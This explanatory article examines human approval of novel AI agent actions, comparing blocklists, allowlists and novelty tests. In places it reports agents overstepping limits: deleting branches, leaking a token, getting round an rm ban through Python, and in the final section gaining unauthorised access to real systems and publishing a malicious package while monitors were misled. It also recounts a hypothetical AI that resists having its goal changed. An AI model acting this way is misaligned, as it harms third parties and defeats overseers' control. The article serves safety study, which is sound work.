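# Human approval of novel AI actions as a safety measure and its limits

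## What does it mean to require approval for an AI's new actions?

Human approval of AI actions is a safety measure in which an AI system stops before doing something and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. It applies to agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to do things such as run a command on a computer, send a message or pay a bill, as well as produce text. An action is one step that can change something outside the system. The point where the agent has to stop is called an approval gate, and the person who decides whether to allow the action is called the approver.

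An approval requirement can cover everything an AI agent does or only some of its actions. One proposal requires approval only for novel actions, meaning those unlike anything the approver has already allowed or the system has already observed. This is attractive because nobody would have to list every bad outcome in advance. A person would review any new action before the agent took it.

Agents are useful because people don't have to specify every action in advance, but this also makes it hard to write down the bad outcomes. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agentic systems as working towards goals over time "without their behavior having been specified in advance". It gives the example of a user outside Japan who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive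 plane ticket to Japan, which nobody had thought to forbid, and the user notices too late for a refund.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, describes incidents from an internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The article gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it may overreach in trying to help, misjudge how far an action's effects extend, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Requiring approval before the action helps against all four, because the approver can refuse a deletion without knowing why the agent proposed it.

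### From advice to products

The 2023 white paper already contained much of the idea and many of the worries about it. Shavit and colleagues advised that users should personally authorise decisions too important to get wrong, such as a large and irreversible payment, and that some actions, such as controlling weapons, should be ruled out altogether. They also suggested that agents periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorises them, so that they don't keep running unwatched. The paper recognised that approvers need enough context to understand what they are allowing. It also noted that a person with many requests has little time for each, and asked whether minimum review times would keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". Finally, it described how an agent could get around a hard-coded limit by sending a permitted email that persuades a human to do what the agent may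 not do itself.

They advised deciding which actions need approval based on the stakes, and gave little weight to whether the agent had done anything similar before. They left open how much a model's track record on a task should count.

Approval gates were common by 2026. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause for a person's decision while the agent is working.

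According to Anthropic's documentation, a programmer using Claude Code in Manual mode might see a box headed "Bash command" (Bash is a program that carries out typed commands). The box contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a line stating that the command requires approval. The programmer can allow the command, allow it and not be asked again about commands of that kind, allow it and switch to another mode, or refuse it. If the programmer refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and carries on. Without a comment, it normally stops and waits. If the programmer chooses not to be asked again, the software saves a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies in later sessions on the same project.

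Before asking the user for approval, the software compares the command with the user's own rules. It checks rules that deny, then rules that require asking, then rules that allow, and applies the first match. A narrow permission therefore cannot make an exception to a broad ban. Most commands that only read, such as one that lists the files in a folder, run without a request for approval. The software, not the model, enforces these permissions, so an instruction in the user's prompt can change what the agent attempts but not what the software allows.

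Anthropic now starts interactive sessions of this product in auto mode, where a second AI model decides whether to approve actions instead of a person. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use the company's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

### Three rules for when to ask

Suppose a small clinic uses an agent for purchasing and record-keeping, and the office manager approves its actions. Over several months she has allowed orders for gloves, syringes and dressings from two suppliers, invoice payments of up to about $500, and a monthly deletion of duplicate patient contacts. These past actions form the precedent set, which the system compares with each new action. The clinic could have the agent ask before every action, before actions on a list of dangerous ones (here, deletions and payments above $1,000), or before anything unfamiliar.

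| Proposed action | Ask before everything | Ask before listed dangers | Ask before anything unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual gloves from the usual supplier for $380 | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Clear out duplicate patient contacts, as every month | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| Open an account with a new supplier and pay $640 in advance | Asks | Runs | Asks |
| Send the patient contact list to a mailing company | Asks | Runs | Asks |

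Requiring an AI to ask before every action takes no foresight, but it exhausts the approver's attention. Wang and colleagues note that a single instruction to Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can set off dozens of approval prompts. The clinic's manager would spend her mornings approving glove orders and would probably stop reading the requests. This loss of attention is called approval fatigue.

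Requiring approval only for a list of dangerous actions spares her this, and much current practice is similar. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, read fifty published specifications for running coding agents without step-by-step prompting. Of these, 36 per cent included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that touched live systems. The last row of the table shows the weakness of a list. Whoever wrote the clinic's list was thinking about money and deletion, so the patient contacts are sent outside the clinic without anyone being asked to approve it.

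When an AI needs approval for new actions, it stops and asks a person before doing anything its rules don't cover, instead of going ahead by default. Several products come close to this. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, has a manual approval mode in which it asks about tool requests the user has not already allowed. It can read and search without asking, but commands that can modify the system need approval because, as GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains, such a command can do anything the user's own account can do. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an `untrusted` policy under which it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the system blocks what the deny rules cover, runs what the allow rules cover, and sends the rest to a person.

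These products rely on an allowlist, a list of actions that may run without approval. All other actions stop or wait. This is the simplest test of novelty, in which an action counts as familiar if it matches an entry. A fuller rule would have to generalise, so that an order for $381 worth of gloves counts as familiar if an order for $380 worth did.

This rule is meant to protect against harms nobody foresaw. The manager supplies examples of acceptable purchases, which she already has, and doesn't need to imagine every way a purchase could go wrong. The agent should also interrupt her less often as precedents accumulate, unlike an agent that asks before every purchase. The case for the rule is strongest when mistakes can't be repaired. Most algorithms that learn as they go, according to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), essentially try all possible behaviours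 to see what works, which makes sense only if no single error is too harmful. An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to try an action to find out whether it is safe.

Novelty is not the same as danger, however. The monthly deletion of duplicates is familiar but could still erase the only correct phone number for a patient. A clinic that adopted the novelty rule would be wise to keep a short list of dangers as well.

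### A request at the clinic

One Tuesday the usual supplier runs out of gloves. The agent finds another firm, and because the clinic has never dealt with it, the following request appears on the manager's screen:

> I'd like to open an account with Harlow Medical and pay $640 in advance for ten cartons of gloves, to be delivered Thursday, because the usual supplier has no stock until the 14th. This would be the first purchase from Harlow and the first payment before delivery.

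When an agent asks a person to approve a new action, the person can allow it or refuse it. The agent is asking for permission, which it can lack even when it has all the relevant information. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 test scenarios about when agents should ask, distinguishes missing information from missing authority. An agent that asks which of two files the user means lacks a fact, while an agent that asks whether it may permanently delete a file lacks authority.

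If the manager approves the request, the payment goes out and the system adds the purchase to the precedent set. She may have accepted only this order, Harlow as a supplier, or payment in advance as a practice, and what the agent can later do without approval depends on which of these the system records. If she refuses, the payment doesn't go out and the agent has to look for another way to get gloves, perhaps a smaller order from the clinic's second supplier. Refusing is also risky, because the clinic may have no gloves by Friday.

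### The argument for safety and its premises

The reasoning behind the gate is short. Every action is either familiar or novel. Familiar actions resemble ones that the manager has accepted, novel ones go to her, and only those she accepts go ahead. Everything the agent does is therefore acceptable. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The system recognises novel actions as novel.
2. The agent stops and asks, and it describes the action truthfully.
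3. The approver judges the request correctly.
4. Actions that are each acceptable remain acceptable together.

Whether an action counts as new depends on which actions the system treats as alike. GitHub warns that if a user approves `rm ./this-file.txt`, which deletes one file, for a whole Copilot CLI session, the user has also allowed `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes nearly everything in the folder. The approval applies to the tool, so the second command does not count as new. Similarly, a clinic system that filed the Harlow order under "glove purchases" could let through a payment ten times as large.

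Whether the agent stops for approval depends partly on whether software or the model itself triggers the request. Claude Code's software halts a command whether or not the model would have stopped. Stopping is less reliable when the model decides when to ask. Pochampally tested ten models, and all ten stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. In one model the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. Even when software enforces the stop, it does not ensure that the request is worded accurately. The manager has only the agent's word that the usual supplier has no stock. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, lists "not manipulating the user" among the standard difficulties of having an advanced AI check things with its user.

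The approver needs both knowledge and attention. Wang and colleagues found products whose prompts amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, so the user has to guess what they are approving. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93 per cent of prompts, which could equally reflect inattention or careful reading of mostly harmless requests.

An approval requirement stops a dangerous novel action only if the system recognises the action, the agent reports it truthfully and the manager refuses it. Suppose each step succeeds for nine in ten of the actions that reach it, and every action missed at any step goes ahead. The requirement then stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of dangerous novel actions. The share let through, or miss rate, is about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for each step alone.

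Perfect performance on all three would still not establish the last premise. Suppose the manager approves the Harlow order, and the gloves arrive on time. Over the following months she approves advance payments for syringes and then for dressings, each at a good discount and each sensible at the time. By autumn the clinic has several thousand dollars with one firm that nobody has checked, and its two old suppliers have closed its accounts. She never received a request to approve that combined result.

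## Why not simply list what the AI must not do?

The clinic's list of dangers didn't protect the patient contacts because its author was thinking about money and deletion. The obvious fix is to add "sending patient data outside the clinic", but nobody knows how to complete such a list. A list that forbids some actions and allows all others is called a blocklist. It takes few resources to run and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If a blocklist could be completed, software could refuse everything on it and run everything else, so the agent would never need to interrupt the manager.

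### Why the list has no end

AI researchers ran into this problem in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to express in formal logic what a program has to know before it can act sensibly. They tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation with someone. The proof worked only after they added the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book. This assumption doesn't follow from logic alone, so a complete description has to state, for every action, everything that the action leaves unchanged. With n actions and m changeable facts, that can take m × n statements. A purchasing agent with 50 kinds of action and 200 facts to track would need up to 10,000, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged. AI researchers call this the frame problem.

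A program can avoid this problem by listing only what each action changes and assuming that everything else stays the same. That assumption may be good enough for proving that a phone call will connect, but it is a weaker basis for safety because an unwanted side effect is often a change that nobody listed.

The call in the telephone exercise can also fail because someone has torn the page out of the book, the phone company printed the wrong number, or the other person has suddenly fallen ill. A programmer can write an exception for each case and will then think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem, and his *Circumscription* illustrates it with a rowboat. Rowing across a river requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone can add another condition no matter how many the programmer writes down.

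McCarthy's remedy was a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. The program assumes that the only obstacles to using the boat are those implied by the facts it already has. If those facts don't imply that the oars are missing, it plans to row. McCarthy treats the result as a conjecture that a new fact can overturn, and he remarks that someone actually standing on a river bank would take it only as a hypothesis.

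Relying on a blocklist means assuming that an action is safe if nothing on the list applies to it. That assumption is weakest in new situations, but the software still runs the action without human review. An approval rule instead requires the software to get a person's approval before it takes an action that has no precedent.

### Who decides when the rules run out

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with agreements that don't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goal that designers give an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would fix the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts have gaps because drafters can't think of every circumstance, thinking and drafting cost money, and some conditions can't be clearly described or verified.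 Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to settle the point when they know more. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The same causes leave gaps in the goals of AI systems, and the paper calls the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

One example comes from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its designers reward it for each box. Later someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker paid on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that she might have to pay for the breakage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Courts and customs fill gaps in written contracts with what lawyers call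 implied terms.

A list of prohibitions can omit a rule the robot needs, and a rule on the list can be wrong in a situation its author didn't foresee. For example, "never break a vase" would be the wrong rule if the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients, because nobody would then care about the vase. But the rule might still be right if the vase were sacred to those patients.

Since gaps are certain, somebody must have the right to decide what happens in them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this point. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) explains that the owner of an asset is whoever may decide how to use it in situations the contract does not cover. He imagines a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Nobody can list all the possible impurities in advance. Ten years later,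 ash proves to be the impurity that matters, and the contract permits coal with a high ash content. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the power plant had bought the mine at the start, it could order the change.

A blocklist leaves this residual right with the AI agent, which may do anything the list omits, while an approval gate gives the right to a person. The clinic's manager doesn't need to foresee Harlow Medical or advance payment, because she decides when the case arises.

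The transfer has drawbacks. In Hart's example, the manager of the mine used to carry out her own ideas for running it better. After the sale she needs the new owner's permission, and she has less reason to come up with ideas. An agent that must ask will likewise lose some good opportunities to delay or refusal. The right to decide can also fail to give real control. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who separate formal authority, the right to choose, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out in practice. Someone who approves requests without understanding them has only formal authority.

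### The nearest unblocked strategy

So far the gaps in the list have been accidents, but an agent that searches for ways to reach a goal will also tend to find them. In McCarthy's paper, someone sets a puzzle about ferrying six people across a river in a rowboat for two, and the solver proposes walking to a bridge upstream. When the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and when helicopters are ruled out too, he proposes a winged horse. McCarthy calls him "an inventive dunce", though he is following every rule he has heard.

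Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* applies this pattern to AI. Suppose an AI system scores each option by how well it serves a goal, and option X scores highest. The designers dislike X, so they ban it by subtracting a penalty from its score. Options outside the ban keep their scores. Options similar to X usually share the features that made it score well, so the new winner is likely to be X', the option most like X that the ban doesn't cover.

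The clinic can put numbers in its rules. Suppose it forbids payments above $1,000 because it doesn't want to hand large sums to firms it barely knows. The agent is trying to save money on gloves, and Harlow offers $200 off a $2,000 order if the clinic pays in advance.

| Option | Saving | Score after a penalty of 1,000 for payments above $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One advance payment of $1,800 | $200 | −800 |
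| Two advance payments of $900, with an extra $5 bank fee | $195 | 195 |
| Payment on delivery | $0 | 0 |

The agent splits the payment. Harlow still has $1,800 before delivering any boxes, and the agent has obeyed the rule. The agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because splitting the payment is the best option left.

Arbital tells a longer story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its encouraged programmers give it more computing power, which lets it think of a wider range of plans, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty for this, which starts a cycle of new harmful plans and new penalties.

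| What the programmers penalise | What the AI turns to next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Cocaine |
| Every drug on the official schedule | Research into a new drug that isn't on the schedule |
| The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | A separate machine that gives people heroin |
| Machines forcibly giving people heroin | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | An advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use |
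| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Taking out the garbage again |

After the last ban, everything seems well and the list looks complete. The AI keeps improving until it is capable enough to stop the programmers from changing its goal. Then it finds that it can alter human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, which the list does not ban. Good behaviour under a blocklist is evidence only about the options the AI can find now, and a more capable AI can find others.

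Arbital concedes in an aside that the story might end less badly if the AI kept checking novel plans with its users indefinitely, without hiding anything or deceiving them, but it advises against relying on that. On this view, approval is a fallback in case the AI's goal is badly chosen, and it works only while the AI is honest.

The argument depends on three conditions. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, or use some other search that can find a similar action when its first choice is forbidden. The domain must contain too many similar actions for anyone to describe them all. And the designers must be unable to define exactly what they value in that domain.

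Tic-tac-toe does not meet the condition of richness. If someone forbids an AI to play in the centre, a programmer can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works almost like the centre but falls outside the rule. Chess has far too many possibilities to check this way, but chess programs don't need endless patches because checkmate is exactly defined and the program can aim at it directly. Some of an agent's tools are as limited as tic-tac-toe. A payment form with two payees and three fixed amounts allows only six payments, which the clinic's manager could review in a minute. Other tools, such as a command line or an email account, allow too many actions to review.

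There is some evidence that the pattern occurs outside thought experiments. Arbital points to companies that respond to a new law by doing the closest thing it still permits. Around 1981, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. It found that warships could serve as fuel tenders and then swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to weaken this trick, but according to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

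*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at Anthropic that tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed because of a technical fault, the agent tried something much worse, which was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and Anthropic also reports that its agent usually finds a safer way to proceed when the reviewer blocks an action. Today's agents do look for another route when one is blocked, and whether it is a better one depends on how much of the reason for the block they understand.

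### Can an AI learn the point of a prohibition?

If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids it to break white vases, it may next break a blue one, and after another ban a red one. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested treating such bans as examples from which the robot should infer a general rule, such as not breaking vases at all. Even the first ban requires some inference of this sort, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. The larger hope is that an AI given a varied enough set of bans could work out very different prohibitions, such as one against imprisoning small children. Armstrong left open whether this can be done, and whether an AI might instead learn to manipulate the person issuing the bans.

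Arbital is pessimistic because human categories are less simple than they feel. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very irregular boundary in chemical terms. "Make people happy, but not in a weird and worthless way" also sounds simple, but if human values are as complicated as Arbital argues, a modest number of labelled examples won't teach an AI which ways are worthless.

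Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about this in the comments on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. The running example is an AI asked to paint every car on Earth pink without running anyone over, using poisonous paint, or painting everything else pink just to be sure. Christiano would have a human reject plans with huge side effects so that the AI learns such effects are unwelcome. He thought it an empirical question which parts of this would be hard to learn, and noted that hand-coding knowledge had a poor record compared with having systems learn it. He agreed that maximising a goal with a few ad hoc exceptions was doomed, and saw this as a reason to avoid building AI systems around explicit goals.

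Yudkowsky worried that a small model might appear to have learned the concept of a side effect perfectly because the test problems resembled the training problems. That success would be little evidence of how a much more capable system would behave in situations unlike those problems. The researchers might learn who was right only when a mistake could no longer be undone. He did not object to pursuing both approaches in parallel.

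Christiano's idea is attractive for an approval gate because each refusal stops one action and also teaches the agent something about similar ones. Yudkowsky's doubt applies most strongly to novel actions, which by definition resemble little in the record. An agent could therefore use past refusals to avoid repeating known mistakes, and still have to ask before taking an action unlike any its approver has judged.

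### Listing what is allowed instead

Because a blocklist is hard to finish, Arbital recommends an allowlist of narrowly defined kinds of plan that people have actively approved.

Blocklists and allowlists will both be incomplete, but a gap in a blocklist leads to harm, while a gap in an allowlist leads to a delay or a question. Suppose an agent could take 10,000 different actions, of which 100 are harmful. A very good blocklist that names 90 of the harmful actions has a miss rate of 10 per cent and stops no harmless ones. An allowlist that names 500 harmless actions stops all 100 harmful ones, but it also stops 9,400 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of about 95 per cent. The burden in daily use would be lighter than this suggests, because the 500 would include the actions the agent needs most.

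In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed whitelisting, which applies an allowlist to the effects of an agent's actions. His agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates what each one is. It might be 95 per cent confident that the thing on the floor is a vase. If it bumps into the vase and breaks it, its confidence shifts to "broken pieces", and it receives a penalty proportional to the probability that shifted. Changes on the whitelist carry no penalty. The agent builds the whitelist from examples of acceptable changes, so it avoids breaking a vase even if nobody has mentioned vases.

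Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each no larger than five squares by five. The agent was rewarded for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With whitelisting, and at reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent completed every level without breaking any. The worlds were tiny and the simulation handled object recognition, so the result shows only that the idea works where the objects and their possible changes are already clear.

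Turner expected whitelisting to help with AI systems in the short and medium term but doubted that it would work for much more capable ones. Some of the weaknesses he described would matter even at the clinic. An agent that wipes a hard drive with a magnet gets no penalty, because the drive is still the same object. For the same reason, it would get no penalty for emailing the patient contacts to a stranger. An agent may also come to divide the world into objects differently. If it starts to see a floor as a set of separate tiles, pulling one up no longer counts as breaking the floor.

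He called the most serious problem clinginess. The agent receives a penalty for any unlisted change it observes, including changes that other people make. This gives it a reason to stop people from changing things and, in the extreme case, to lock away everything of value. A blocklist doesn't create this incentive unless someone writes the bans carelessly.

An allowlist also has to grow, or the people using the agent are limited to what the list's writers thought of at the start. Turner suggested having the agent propose additions for people to approve, and designing it to be indifferent to their answer so that it has no motive to manipulate them. This uses human approval of novel actions to maintain the list.

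### How allowlists widen in use

Claude Code's permission settings are an example of how busy people maintain such lists. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for Bash commands. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Most of these rules were very broad. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed any command that begins with the name of an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. One such rule is `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program. A Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other commands, and Anthropic considers these rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing everything. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had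 given the agent almost unlimited permission.

A broad permission can let an agent get around a blocklist. Suppose a user forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but allows `python:*` because the agent runs Python all day. The agent tries `rm` and the software refuses. The agent then writes three lines of Python that delete the same files, and the software runs them because the command begins with "python".

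Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. An allowlist protects the user only while its entries are narrow, and each interruption gives the user a reason to write a broader entry. In auto mode, the software now suspends the broadest allow-rules so that the commands they cover go to the automatic reviewer. The rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

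### A short list of absolute bans

Blocklists are still useful for actions that are so bad and so easy to recognise that there is no point in asking about them. If the clinic's manager should never allow the agent to send out patient records, asking her only creates a chance that she will approve it by mistake. Suppose she wrongly approves one such request in twenty. A ban enforced by software would stop that one too, provided the software recognises the action.

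Claude Code has a category of this kind, which Anthropic calls hard denies. It covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and Anthropic designed its automatic reviewer never to approve this. A user who wants to do it anyway must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own bans, which apply even when an employee asks for an exception. Enforcement still takes judgement, because the reviewer has to distinguish routinely sending code to the team's private repository from leaking it to a public one, and it can misjudge where the code is going.

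Governments and international bodies discuss similar bans as "red lines". In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for internationally agreed red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The AI researcher Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council contributed to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which distinguishes ways people must not use AI from things AI systems must not do even when a user asks. Its examples of the latter include self-copying, breaking into computer systems and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. It describes red lines as "not intended to be exhaustive".

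A list of prohibitions is workable if it doesn't claim to be complete, because it can then be limited to cases where a ban works well. The World Economic Forum wants each red line to be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same in every country and context. Several of its own proposed red lines don't meet these criteria. Whether an answer counts as help with a weapon depends on what the user already knows and intends, and defamation law differs between jurisdictions. A ban on breaking into computer systems fits the criteria better, although someone still has to establish who authorised the access.

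An agent could also reach a banned result through actions that aren't banned. For example, one that is barred from copying itself could persuade a person to make the copy, much as Shavit and colleagues imagined an agent using a permitted email to get around a hard-coded limit. A short list of bans therefore needs another rule for everything outside it. At the clinic, the software could block the agent from sending patient records to anyone outside, let it reorder the usual gloves, and refer any order from a new supplier to the manager.

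Each ban will also block some legitimate cases. Eventually a patient will need a hospital referral with the records attached, and someone on staff will have to send it by hand. Staff could tolerate this with a few bans, but with two hundred they would be doing much of the agent's work, and somebody would probably start writing exceptions.

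## How can a system tell that an action is new?

The clinic's software has to generalise from past approvals. If the manager has allowed a $380 glove order, the software should run one for $381 without asking again. But it should not generalise so far that it treats a first payment to Harlow Medical as familiar.

### Drawing the boundary tightly

Arbital describes an approach based on conservative concepts. A conservative concept is a rule that is fairly simple and lets in as few things as possible. Suppose someone has a category of numbers in mind. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit:

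| Rule | Is it simple? | What else it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Very | −1, 21 and infinitely many others |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Fairly | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | A little less | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No, it just repeats the examples | Nothing |

A program that looks for the simplest rule picks the odd numbers. A conservative program picks the odd numbers or the primes from 3 to 19. The bottom row corresponds to an allowlist of exact matches, which would stop the $381 order.

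Suppose an AI has to make a burrito after seeing twenty good ones. The simplest rule that separates burritos from other objects may not exclude poisoned burritos. The designers could show the AI a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as bad, but the AI might then use ricin, and if they added an example with ricin, it could still use radioactive iodine. The blocklist would never be complete. A conservative rule relies on the good examples instead. None of the twenty contained poison, so a new burrito that closely resembles them probably won't either, even if nobody thought about poison.

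A new burrito has to resemble earlier ones in more than appearance, because a poisoned burrito can look the same in a picture. A comment on the Arbital page describes a robot used by the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, which had learned to recognise when a block was in a slot and then had to put it there. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where its cameras showed the block as if it were in the slot. Adding data on the robot's joint positions apparently fixed this.

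Conservative planning applies the same idea to how an agent carries out a task. The agent prefers plans that resemble ones people have already approved, so it would make a burrito by buying and cooking ingredients rather than by using nanotechnology. If an unusual step has a real advantage, the agent can flag it for the user to check. The clinic's agent might plan to get gloves by checking the stock, comparing prices, opening an account with Harlow and paying in advance. It has often checked stock and compared prices, so the manager would need to check only the new account and the advance payment.

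Yudkowsky warned that even a narrow boundary may contain dangerous cases, and that strong optimisation may find them. Suppose the boundary contains 10,000 possible glove orders, one of which is dangerous. An agent that picks a typical order will almost never choose the dangerous one, but an agent that ranks them all by price will choose it if the defect that makes the gloves dangerous also makes them the cheapest. Yudkowsky also described an AI trained on stale burritos labelled bad and fresh ones labelled good. It might push freshness far beyond that of any real burrito, because fresher was always better in its data.

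Christiano thought that a capable learner would handle this without special work on conservatism if people had a reliable way to check whether something was a burrito. He understood Yudkowsky to doubt that anyone could build a good enough check. He also objected that a conservative agent would be at a significant disadvantage to one that wasn't.

### Which features count

Any test of similarity needs features to compare. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved what is now called the ugly duckling theorem, which implies that no choice of features is neutral. If every possible way of grouping a finite set of things counts as a property, every pair of different things shares the same number of properties. By this measure, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

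Suppose a clinic's AI system could take three actions: ordering gloves for $380, ordering gloves for $381, and emailing the patient list to a stranger. These actions form eight possible groups, including the empty one. The two glove orders appear together in two groups, the pair and the full set. The $380 order and the email also appear together in two groups, so counting shared groups doesn't show that the glove orders are more alike. They are more alike only if someone decides that being a glove order matters more than being "either the $380 order or the email". People find this choice obvious, but software has to get it from a designer or from training data.

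How well a detector works can depend on what information it sees. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors to distinguish normal sessions of an agent's tool use from sessions that an attacker had manipulated. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random manipulated session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that saw little more than tool names and response lengths scored about 0.64, while those that also saw the content scored about 0.89 or higher.

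Sometimes the important feature doesn't appear in the command. A `git push`, which uploads code, can look the same whether the code goes to a team's private repository or leaks to a public one, so Anthropic's automatic reviewer now checks the destination before the upload runs. It also checks for unsaved changes before it judges `git reset --hard`, which can discard them.

An action can be new as a command, in its effect or in its setting. Software can check the command most easily, but the command is often a poor guide to whether the action is new. For example, a Python script that deletes the same temporary files as last week's `rm` command is new only as a command.

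*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system in which a reviewing model receives an agent's command and a report of its effects. If the model allows the command, the system keeps the result of running it. If the model blocks it, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to retry the same operation in another form. The reviewing model must also look for delayed effects, such as code that will run at the next startup, and must not treat seeing no effect as proof of safety. This approach suits actions that a system can try out and discard, so it does not suit a payment to Harlow.

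The setting can matter even when the command and its immediate effect look the same. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents can be set to edit files freely in the user's workflow and data folders but to ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. An edit there could change the agent's own permissions. Folders are easy to list, but other changes of setting are harder to anticipate. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests agents on some of these changes by removing tools, changing permissions or adding decoys to an existing task.

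### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Attacking a target is normal in such an exercise, so the models were taking familiar actions in a new setting.

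In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It read that a simulated user regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them had leaked to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model generally described the internet as a simulation.

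Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies labelled 79 per cent of the outputs as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. The method may explain part of this gap, because the copies answered a direct question while the lower figure counts only what the model wrote unprompted.

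But the model's answers to direct questions also changed during the run. Anthropic asked the model at many points in the record whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of its answers shortly after it committed to the upload, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. When the tool output included an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet, the model stopped using its original upload route but still looked for a simulated route in 22 per cent of the replays.

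Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included the company, because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. The model almost never questioned this assumption.

An approval gate that relied on these models to detect the new setting would probably have failed. A separate check on the tool outputs would have used better evidence, but it would also have needed to exclude the agent's explanation. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

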